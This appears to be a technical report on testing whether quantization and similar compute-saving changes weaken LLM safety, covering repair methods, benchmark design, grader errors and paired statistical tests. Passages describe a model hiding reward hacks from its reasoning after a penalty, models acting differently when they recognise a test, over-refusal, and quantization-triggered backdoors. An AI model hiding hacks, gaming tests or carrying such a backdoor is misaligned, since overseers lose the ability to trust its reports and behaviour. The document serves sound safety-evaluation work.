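|---|---|---|---|---|
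| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 1.9% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | Groups of 64 | 7.3% | about 3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4-bit | 10.2% | Groups of 64 | 4.2% | about 3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3-bit | 51.6% | Groups of 64 | 7.6% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 43.8% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 6.9% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | 91.8% | Groups of 64 | 2.7% | about 3% |

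Choosing the repair takes about 35 GPU-minutes per model, and the repairs slow serving by less than 1%. Mistral still loses 7.3% of its refusals after the repair, so the repaired version needs its own safety test. A more precise cache may be better for a model like that.

### Repairing the weights

Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, retrains a quantized model to answer as it did before quantization. Both versions respond to the same prompts, and DPO trains the quantized model to prefer the full-precision model's response over its own. The method updates only the weights that most influence the responses. It estimates a weight's influence by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the loss.

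By default, the top 60% of weights count as "safety-critical" and are updated. With that setting, a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.8% of harmful instructions after 1.2 GPU-hours of training. Updating every weight lowered the compliance rate to 1.6% but took 2.1 GPU-hours. Updating only the top 20% took half a GPU-hour, and the model complied with 13.9% of harmful instructions.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the preference training. Ordinary DPO, starting from a QLoRA model, reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. Q-resafe's advantage over DPO is therefore mainly that it uses less compute. At 2 bits, Q-resafe left the compliance rate at 12.4%, so it can't fully make up for very coarse rounding.

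A second version of Q-resafe needs no training. It keeps the most influential weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. This brought the Llama model's attack success rate to within about one percentage point of the full-precision model's under each sampling setting. But if this version also used the 60% default, keeping that share of the weights at 16 bits, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight before counting the scales. It would then save only 30% of the memory, compared with 75% if every weight were stored at 4 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects selected weights, and finds that quantization generally harms safety but occasionally improves it.

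Alignment-aware quantization, the method that scored 60.1 in Wee and colleagues' comparison, builds the protection into the quantizer. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights by a matrix and the inputs by that matrix's inverse. The two cancel, so the model's output stays the same until rounding, but the choice of matrix affects which errors the rounding introduces. The method chooses the matrix by minimizing

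KL(tuned || quantized) − 0.75 × KL(pretrained || quantized).

The first term keeps the quantized model close to the safety-trained one. The second pushes it away from the pretrained model, which never learned to refuse. Each term covers only 500 tokens. The first uses the tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probability, and the second uses those on which the safety-trained and pretrained models differ most. The calibration data is still ordinary text, with no harmful prompts.

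This method takes only slightly longer than the one it builds on, about 26 minutes rather than 22 to quantize Llama 2 7B on one A100 processor, and the finished models run at the same speed. It also requires the pretrained model, which is a problem for anyone who has only the chat version. The table gives SafetyBench scores with weights and activations at 4 bits.

| Model | Full precision | Best existing method | Alignment-aware |
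|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

The gains on Llama 2 and Mistral are less than a point. On Llama 3.1, the score of 60.1 came from giving the second term a weight of 0.75. The other four weights tested gave scores between 58.1 and 59.0, so part of the gain may be due to a lucky choice of weight.

SafetyBench is also a poor test of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the refusal direction deliberately removed, and that version scored 73.9, the same as the original. Wee and colleagues do report fewer successful attacks on AdvBench with their method than with existing ones, but only for one model, Qwen2-7B.

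Over-refusal needs a separate test after this repair. Suppose the tuned model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9 and the pretrained model with probability 0.2. If refusing and complying are the only options, the formula's value keeps falling as the quantized model's refusal probability rises past 0.9 towards 1. The method can only influence rounding errors, which limits the effect, but it could also increase refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

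The simplest repair is to use more bits. This takes no training and usually brings the model closer to the original in every respect, but it uses more memory. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 20 gigabytes at 5 bits per weight, about the size of Q4_K_M in Kaya's builds, and 34 gigabytes at the 8.5 bits of Q8_0. More bits don't guarantee safety, though. Chen and colleagues found that 8-bit AWQ raised attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 3.4 to 15.9 points under matched sampling settings, almost as much as the 4-bit version did.

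### Safety tests of the format that ships

A safety report for the full-precision model doesn't cover the quantized file that people download. Kaya points out that a third party often makes the 4-bit copy with a single command, and that people usually check only its capability. A limited search, which may have missed some documentation, found no developer that publishes refusal and honesty results for both the full-precision model and the low-precision version it releases.

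Testing the released file also matters for security, because an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once quantized.

An auditor should ask for test results from the exact file that will be deployed, run with the deployment's engine and cache precision. The record should state who quantized the model, the method and group size, and any calibration data. If an operator later changes the cache setting or downloads a different build, the old results no longer apply. In Kadadekar's audit, generating and grading the safety responses took about one GPU-hour per build on average, so for models of that size the compute required is a poor reason to skip testing.

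## Choosing safety tests and graders

A safety test consists of prompts, settings for generating the replies, and a grader that labels each reply. Public benchmarks such as HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench supply harmful prompts, but *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack success rate also depends on the settings and the grader. A developer checking a compute-saving change therefore has to use the same prompts, settings and grader for the models trained with and without it. The prompts also have to cover honesty and robustness, which those benchmarks test only in part.

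### Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes

A refusal test should pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks similar. A model passes a pair only if it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass none. Suppose the model trained without the shortcut refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, while the model trained with it refuses 97% and 40%. If errors on the two kinds of request are unrelated, the shortcut lowers the share of pairs passed from 85.5% to 58.2%, even though the model trained with it would look safer on a test that used only harmful requests.

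XSTest, the best-known public test of this kind, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. It may now be too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites close to saturated, which leaves little room for two versions of a model to score differently. Some developers also train on similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* treats its XSTest results as in-distribution because the test overlaps with the training data.

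New pairs therefore have to be harder. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 pairs and added them to 100 from JailbreakBench. Each harmless prompt shared sensitive words with its harmful partner and had an ambiguous, educational or fictional framing. Models refused about 18–20% of these harmless prompts. The paper avoided harmless prompts with an obviously protective purpose, such as asking how to prevent a crime, because models almost never refuse them.

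López-Ávila and colleagues paired prompts about the same event or institution that differed only in the task, with one asking for a factual explanation and the other for persuasion. They also put dangerous-sounding words into harmless contexts, such as "morphine" in academic chemistry. Harmful prompts can be difficult to produce. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), which studies another way to save compute, used a version of Llama 3 70B with weakened safety training to write them because the standard version refused. Its set had 312 harmful and 312 harmless prompts, but only 140 close pairs.

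The mix of topics affects what the test can detect. The 200 pairs written for *The Safety Operator* include 46 on fraud and deception but only six on self-harm, enough to reveal only a very large regression in that category. Copyright requests can add noise because replies to the same request often vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 replies had the same label. Of the copyright requests, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Copyright results should be reported separately so that this noise does not hide a change in more serious categories.

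### False claims, guessing and flattery

An honesty test needs questions the model can answer as well as ones it can't, because a model that always output "I don't know" would never give a false answer. SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, labels each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose a model trained without a compute-saving shortcut gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, while the same model trained with one gets 55 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 15. Accuracy falls by only five points, but among the questions not answered correctly, the share answered wrongly instead of declined rises from 50% to 67%.

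SimpleQA Verified can't detect false statements in the middle of a long answer, and it has no unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench includes them, such as questions with missing information or a false premise, and scores whether the model declines to answer. It is less useful for measuring whether the model recognises the limits of its own knowledge, an ability that distillation might damage.

The "Are you sure?" test in SycophancyEval measures sycophancy by challenging the model's answers and counting how often it drops a correct one. The tester should also challenge wrong answers, so that a model that never changes its answer does not pass. The test does not detect excessive praise for a user's work, and its single challenge applies much less pressure than ten turns of insistence.

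### Whether the reasoning discloses what the model did

A reasoning model's stated reasoning can also be misleading if it omits something that influenced the answer. Anthropic researchers checked for this in 2025 with a hint test. In this test, the tester adds a clue to a question, such as a note that an expert chose answer C. If the clue changes the model's answer, the grader checks whether the reasoning mentions the clue. The test covers only influences the tester planted and requires access to the reasoning.

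A training mistake at Google shows how disclosure can get worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning. This was not done to save compute, so it is not evidence that any of the five shortcuts has the same effect.

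The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

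If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A tester who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. Testers therefore need to find hacks in the solutions or actions first, then check whether the reasoning mentions them.

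Length penalties could plausibly reduce disclosure too, because admitting to a hack takes tokens. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning should compare how often the model fails to mention the hints or hacks it uses before and after the change.

### Rewording, long conversations, languages and tools

Robustness tests put requests in harder forms. The table gives one public test for each form.

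| Form | Test | What it scores | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded and adversarial requests | StrongREJECT | How specific and useful a harmful answer is, including under jailbreaks | Attacks that adapt to the model's replies |
| Long conversations | MHJ, a set of jailbreaks people wrote over several turns | Whether the model ends up giving a harmful answer | Saved user turns may not fit what a new model says |
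| Other languages | MultiJail | Unsafe answers to the same requests in ten languages | Over-refusal, because it has no harmless requests |
| Tool use | AgentHarm | Refusal and completion of harmful tasks with simulated tools | Malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages the model reads |

The simplest attack is to send the same request again, and a test that tries each prompt once does not measure how often this works. Larsen found that at least one of 20 replies complied for 454 combinations of prompt and model, about 13% of the total. For these combinations, an attacker would typically need two attempts to get a harmful answer, and five attempts would be enough for 69% of them.

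Conversation tests need a control for chance refusals. A door-in-the-face attack makes a large request, which the model refuses, and then a smaller one. If the model refused the smaller request by chance when first asked for it alone, a tester could wrongly attribute a later answer to the conversation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reduces this risk by repeating each refused request four times in fresh conversations, except for requests in its harmful tier.

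To test other languages, the tester should translate the same prompts, so that differences in topic aren't mistaken for differences between languages. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, used one model to translate 40 English prompts into seven languages and another to translate them back, which exposes gross translation errors. Ferrara also notes that *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found the damage from quantization was worst in languages other than English, so an English-only test could miss it.

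### Bias that refusal tests miss

Ferrara shows that a quantized model can pass its refusal tests while its open-ended answers become more biased. The study compared builds of Qwen3.6-27B at four levels of precision. StrongREJECT measured refusal, and BBQ, a multiple-choice test, measured whether the model avoided stereotypes when a question gave too little information to answer. MBTP and CEB used open-ended prompts, and a grader counted the answers that endorsed a stereotype or continued a text in a biased way. The table gives the results as percentages.

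| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| XSTest over-refusal | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| BBQ accuracy | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| MBTP bias, Qwen3-8B as grader | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| MBTP bias, independent grader | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| CEB bias, Qwen3-8B as grader | – | 3.5 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| CEB bias, independent grader | – | 13.5 | 23.0 | 37.6 |

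The best evidence is the rise in bias on CEB from the 4-bit to the 2-bit build, which both graders found in about 960 answers per build. Refusal did not fall between those builds. The 1-bit build is weaker evidence because it is a separately made low-bit model. Neither open-ended test has a 16-bit result, so the study can't show that the 4-bit build is more biased than the original.

On MBTP, the conclusion depends on the grader. Scores from Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family as the model it was grading, showed little bias, but the amount rose with each reduction in precision. Claude Sonnet 5's scores showed about five times as much bias in the 4-bit build and almost no trend below 4 bits. In a check on 160 answers, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 85%, but Qwen3-8B's scores were uncorrelated with either. An independent grader rescored the 48 answers from the 1-bit build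 that Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped and found no biased content in ten.

The pattern also appeared in Gemma 4 31B, where the independent grader's MBTP rate rose from 27.6% at 4 bits to 31.7% at 2 bits while refusal stayed near 96%. In a screen of five smaller model families, every change from 8 to 2 bits was within the margin of error. The over-refusal rate of 33% is suspiciously high for XSTest, on which ThinkSafe reported 0.4% for Qwen3-8B, so the grading may account for part of it.

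Ferrara suggests that safety training directly reinforces refusals, so the model favors refusing by a wide margin and the small errors from rounding rarely change whether it refuses. The model is trained less directly to avoid volunteering stereotypes, so smaller errors can make it volunteer one. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

Individual answers on a multiple-choice test can change even when the average score is stable. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models of up to about 7 billion parameters on 12,148 BBQ items. At 4 bits, the models' answers became biased on 2.5–5.6% of items, although perplexity rose by less than 3%. At 3 bits, this happened on 6–21% of previously unbiased items.

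### How graders fail

Keyword matching counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, from March 2026, still uses such a filter on XSTest and describes it as standard practice. The filter misses refusals in unusual wording, counts gibberish as compliance, and counts helpful answers that open with an apology as refusals. These errors may not affect both versions of a model equally. Kadadekar found that dangerous quantized builds tended to lose their stock refusal openings, so a keyword filter would overstate the drop in refusals if those builds sometimes still refused in other words.

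A reply that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still not help with it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore reports separate labels for refusal and harm, both from WildGuard, a model trained to grade safety. With both labels, a developer can tell a model that has become dangerous from one that has become incoherent, although the harm label also counts replies that only repeat the request or begin to comply.

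Language models grade more flexibly than keyword filters, but they differ in what they count as a refusal. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the replies, but Llama labeled 87.0% as refusals and Claude only 80.4%. If a developer had used Llama to grade the model trained with full compute and Claude to grade the one trained with a shortcut, the refusal rate would have appeared to fall by 6.6 points even if the replies were identical.

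The same grader must therefore label both versions, with the same instructions and model version, preferably in one batch. If the grader has changed, an old score for the version trained without the shortcut can't be reused. The grader's temperature should be zero, because random variation affects its labels too. Larsen left Claude, the grader, at its default temperature. Qwen2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, and Claude labeled those replies inconsistently for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, it did so for 1 of 643.

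A shared grader can still favour one version's style. A second grader from another model family helps reveal this if it also labels both versions. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counts a refusal only when two graders from different families agree, and it records blocks by the provider's filter separately. Counting those blocks as refusals could hide that a model had stopped refusing.

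Human labels are a useful check, but people disagree too. Ferrara cites a 2026 study by Ghafouri and colleagues in which excluding annotators with highly variable labels reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. People should label a random sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote them, and then the replies on which the model graders disagree. The random sample is needed to catch mistakes that both graders can make.

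Replies that hit the length limit need their own label. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) gives an example in which a model refused 5 of 100 harmless requests and the limit cut off another 21 replies. Counting everything except clear compliance as refusal would have put the over-refusal rate at 26%. If a version trained with less compute wrote shorter replies and finished them all, over-refusal would seem to fall from 26% to 5% with no change in what the model refused. On harmful prompts, the limit cut off at most nine replies in any condition, so the same rule made little difference.

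### Testing with the settings users will get

The same model can refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. Larsen tested each of four models at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 combinations of temperature and seed. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at a single temperature.

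| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Some of these changes are only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts that changed label across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the refusal rate can stay stable even when labels change.

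Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, reduces the variation but does not remove it. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical replies across the five seeds for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because of tiny differences in how the processors rounded numbers.

Testing only at temperature zero can also miss harmful answers that users will see. A model that complies with a harmful request 10% of the time at the temperature users get may refuse it every time at temperature zero. Five samples at the users' temperature have a 41% chance of including at least one harmful answer, and ten have a 65% chance. But higher temperatures don't always raise the average compliance rate. The lowest rate in Larsen's tests, 3.0%, was at temperature 1.0, possibly because the replies were less coherent.

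For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, one reply per prompt matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1.0, one reply matched 90.3% of the time and three replies matched 94.8%. Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. But the majority label can be safe even when some replies are harmful, so the developer should record the share of harmful replies to each prompt instead. All four models tested had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

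Reasoning settings can also affect test results. When the tested models had reasoning on, Qwen3-8B labeled Qwen3.6-27B's MBTP responses as biased about half as often, but the rate for Gemma 4 31B hardly changed. If users can switch reasoning on and off, the developer has to test both modes.

A model file's name is not enough to identify its precision. Ferrara found that a "4-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B averaged 5.2 bits per weight because some parts of the network stayed at higher precision. The same file can also run its calculations at different precision, depending on the serving software. The test record should therefore include the software and its settings, as well as the system prompt and the length limit.

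Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected results in alignment evaluations. Prompts that resemble ordinary use reduce this effect. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts doesn't eliminate the problem, because a shortcut could change how often the model recognises the test.

### A short set for every change and a longer one for release

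The suggested prompt counts in the table for two test sets are starting points based on judgement. The right number depends on how small a drop the developer needs to detect.

| Test | Every change | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes | 300 (150 pairs) | 1,000 (500 pairs) |
| Factual questions, half of them unanswerable | 200 | 1,000 |
| Challenges to right and wrong answers | 100 | 300 |
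| Hints that the reasoning should disclose | 100 | 300 |
| Reworded requests and jailbreaks | 100 | 500 |
| Long conversations | – | 200 |
| Pairs in other languages | 100 (10 pairs in each of 5 languages) | 1,000 (100 pairs in each of 5 languages) |
| Harmful and harmless tasks with tools | – | 200 |
| Open-ended questions that invite stereotypes | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The short set produces 3,000 replies per version at three replies per prompt, and the release set produces 25,000 at five, plus the extra turns in conversations and tool tasks. Kadadekar's audit took about one GPU-hour for 468 replies. At that rate, the short set would take about six GPU-hours per version and the release set just over 50. A larger model, or one that reasons at length, would need more GPU time.

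The short set should stay the same so that a slow decline over several changes is visible. Part of the release set should be new for each release and hidden from the people who train the model, because they could otherwise accidentally tune the model to the prompts.

A developer with dozens of versions to compare could screen them before running either set. Huang and colleagues score a model without generating any text, by measuring how closely its internal activations on harmful prompts align with the refusal direction of a trusted version. For Gemma 3 4B, each additional version took about 41 seconds, compared with an hour and three quarters for generating and grading replies. Across 18 models, the score put 83% of pairs in the same order as their measured attack success rates.

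That screen is risky for quantized models because in Kadadekar's audit the refusal direction barely changed, even in versions that had stopped refusing. A low score is a good reason to test a version sooner, but versions with high scores still need testing.

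## Comparing the cheaper version with the full-cost version

Two versions of a model almost never give identical results on a safety test, so a developer has to work out whether the shortcut caused the difference. In a fixed order, the developer decides how large a loss would be unacceptable, runs both versions on the same prompts, and counts the labels that changed in each direction. The developer then compares the results with those of a variant that should behave the same, and only after that tests for a difference and for equivalence.

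### The margin and the paired run

The margin is the largest drop in safety the developer will accept. The developer must set it before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a margin that the cheaper version passes. A margin of 2 percentage points allows 20 extra harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. If the full-cost version complies with only 2% of those requests, the cheaper version could fail twice as often and still pass, so the most serious categories need a tighter margin.

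Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend writing down the whole plan in advance, including how many labels the developer expects to change and the smallest effect the test could detect. They also recommend keeping the result for every prompt. In their own pilot they kept only averages, so they couldn't measure how many answers changed between 16-bit and 4-bit models. Rewording the template around each question moved accuracy by 2 to 10 points in that pilot, while quantization moved it by at most 3.2 points. The range is rough because they tried each template on only 50 questions, but both versions clearly need to be tested with the same template.

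Using the same prompts for both versions removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the number of questions needed for each of 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. Treating the two scores as independent required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as analysing the results question by question.

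### Counting changes in each direction

Let n be the number of prompts. Let b be the number on which only the cheaper version fails, for example by complying with a harmful request, and c the number on which only the full-cost version fails. Then

shift = (b − c) / n

churn = (b + c) / n

A positive shift is a loss of safety. Churn is the share of prompts whose label changed, in either direction.

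A November 2026 study by Kaya shows how differently a compressed model can behave from the original. It compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with compressed versions of each. In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. In the other, they received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves. A language model labelled the replies. Some counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

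| Model and build | Setting | Only the compressed build complied (b) | Only the original complied (c) | Churn | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | Reply started | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | Reply started | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Reply started | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | Reply started | 18 | 27 | 8.0% | −1.6 |
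| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Jailbreaks | 13 | 54 | 16.8% | −10.3 |

In the first setting, the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B changed almost the same number of labels. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe overall, but Llama-3.2-3B did not, because equal numbers of its labels changed in each direction.

After quantization, Llama-3.2-3B complied with far fewer jailbreak prompts, a drop of 10.3 points. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), while its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Quantization had made the model more likely to refuse prompts written in that style, but no better at recognising harm. The result for harmless requests comes from 210 prompts and an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in jailbreak compliance.

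### The null comparison

A null comparison sets the full-cost version against a variant that should behave the same, to measure how many labels change when nothing important has changed. Kaya used 8-bit builds, which predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals. But only 8% of the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B's replies matched the original's token for token, and 9.6% of the labels changed. A slight difference in one probability can change an early word, which then affects the rest of the reply.

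Running the full-cost version twice is a simpler null comparison. In Kaya's set-up, rerunning 100 prompts gave identical text. Servers that process many requests at once are less consistent, even at temperature zero. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of replies were identical between runs, depending on the model. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal labels changed, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

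The null comparison, between two runs of the original model, has to use the same settings as the comparison between the original and the cheaper version. When Kaya raised the temperature from zero to 0.7, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B differed on 18.9% of prompts, and the original and the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%. A developer who saw only the second figure might think quantization had changed about a fifth of the model's decisions.

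An 8-bit build may not be a good null. One 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 2.8 percentage points less often than the original, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A developer should therefore check the null's shift as well as its churn. If the null shifts as much as the cheaper version does, the test can't show whether the shortcut had an effect. For a shortcut in training, the natural null is a second full-cost run with a different random seed, the number that sets the order of the training data and other random choices.

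### Testing for a difference

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose labels changed. If the shortcut made no difference on average, each of those labels would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The test gives the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. For Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, the changed labels split 68 to 33, and 101 tosses would split at least that unevenly less than once in 1,000 tries.

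The same shift is weaker evidence when more labels change overall. If 168 labels had changed one way and 133 the other, the shift would still be 6.2 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided version of the test, which checks only for losses and detects smaller ones with the same data. On about 20,000 benchmark questions, it flagged a 0.3-point drop in a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy after its key-value cache was reduced to 8 bits. A two-sided test is safer for refusal, because a large shift towards refusing can indicate over-refusal, as it did in Llama-3.2-3B.

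A significant result establishes the direction of a change more firmly than its size. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which build wrote each reply. The hand labels put Qwen2.5-3B's shift at 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), about three times the figure from the language model's labels. Most of the disagreement between the two sets of labels involved replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply. The language model had given the two replies different labels in 101 pairs. The hand labels differed in only 43 of those pairs, but 34 of the 43 changed in the same direction as the overall shift.

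### Testing for equivalence

If McNemar's test finds no difference, the versions may be alike or the test may have been too small. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof and assumes the cheaper version is unacceptable until the data rule that out. With a reasonably large set of prompts, the version passes if

shift + 1.645 × √( (churn − shift²) / n ) < margin

The left side is the largest loss still compatible with the data, with a 5% risk of error. An equivalence test also limits the shift in the other direction. Kaya required the 90% interval to lie between −5 and +5 points. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build passed in the first setting, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0.

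A build that passes at a 5-point margin may still fail at a stricter one. The formula above gives Qwen2.5-3B's 8-bit build an interval of about −1.4 to +2.9 points. The build would pass at 5 points and fail at 2, even though its measured shift was only 0.7. With 562 prompts, a harmless change can easily fail a 2-point test.

The two tests can also seem to disagree. With 6,000 prompts, 10% churn and a shift of 1 point, McNemar's test would show a significant loss, while the non-inferiority test would show that the loss is below the 2 points the developer decided to accept. Both would be right, because the cheaper version is slightly worse but within that limit.

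*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compared 4-bit builds with the most precise ones on 542 programming tasks, using a margin of 3 points. After correction for multiple tests, the result at 3 billion parameters met the 0.05 significance threshold, but the results at 1.5 and 7 billion narrowly missed it, with p-values of 0.051. Narrowly missing the threshold isn't evidence of harm, and the sensible response is to run a new, larger test planned in advance.

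### How many prompts a test needs

If the two versions are truly equal on average, the number of prompts needed to show it is about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / margin²

The first number gives a version whose true loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of passing, and the second gives a version with no loss an 80% chance. With 10% churn and a 2-point margin, n = 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 1,550. The table gives n for other cases, rounded up to the next ten.

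| Churn | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 780 | 350 | 130 |
| 10% | 6,190 | 1,550 | 690 | 250 |
| 20% | 12,370 | 3,100 | 1,380 | 500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A true loss of half the margin also quadruples it, because only the other half is left to allow for chance variation. At 10% churn and with one reply per prompt, the 500 harmful requests in the release set suggested in the previous section can rule out a loss of more than about 3.5 points. The 150 in the short set can only rule out a loss of more than about 6.4 points.

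When the model samples its replies at random, the developer can take several per prompt and compare the share that are harmful. Five replies per prompt cut the variance from sampling replies to a fifth. McNemar's test requires a single yes-or-no label for each version on each prompt, so Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for other scores. This method draws prompts from the test set at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's two results together, and recalculates the difference between the versions. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the difference varies. Extra replies don't replace extra prompts, because the shortcut may affect some kinds of request more than others.

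Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each request appears in five wordings and the changes within each group of five have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many prompts, or about 2,790 instead of 1,550.

Many off-the-shelf calculators are designed for independent groups, and reducing their answers to allow for pairing can also introduce errors. Kotawala found that with three of five common formulas and tools, this reduction gives about half the correct number, 515 instead of 1,028 in the worked example.

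Kübler and colleagues suggest saving compute by dropping questions whose results rarely change. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong, which were nearly half. The remaining questions still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 changes caused by 4-bit quantization. This is a good way to screen many candidates, but it has a serious weakness for safety because it would drop the harmful requests that the full-cost version always refuses, and a new failure on one of those may matter most.

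### What caused the shifts

Kaya also asked why two 4-bit builds shifted in opposite directions. Any disturbance of that size might push a given model the same way, or the direction might depend on exactly how each weight was rounded. A developer who knew which explanation was right would know whether one 4-bit build can stand in for another.

To separate the two, Kaya made matched perturbations, which change the weights by as much as quantization does but in a different pattern. Let E be the rounding error, the 4-bit weights minus the original ones. Kaya shuffled E within small groups of weights in three versions and replaced it with random noise of the same size in three others. A mirror version subtracted E from the original weights instead of adding it. Another version added half of E, and another added twice E. The table gives the shift in points for each model in the setting where its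 4-bit build had shifted.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

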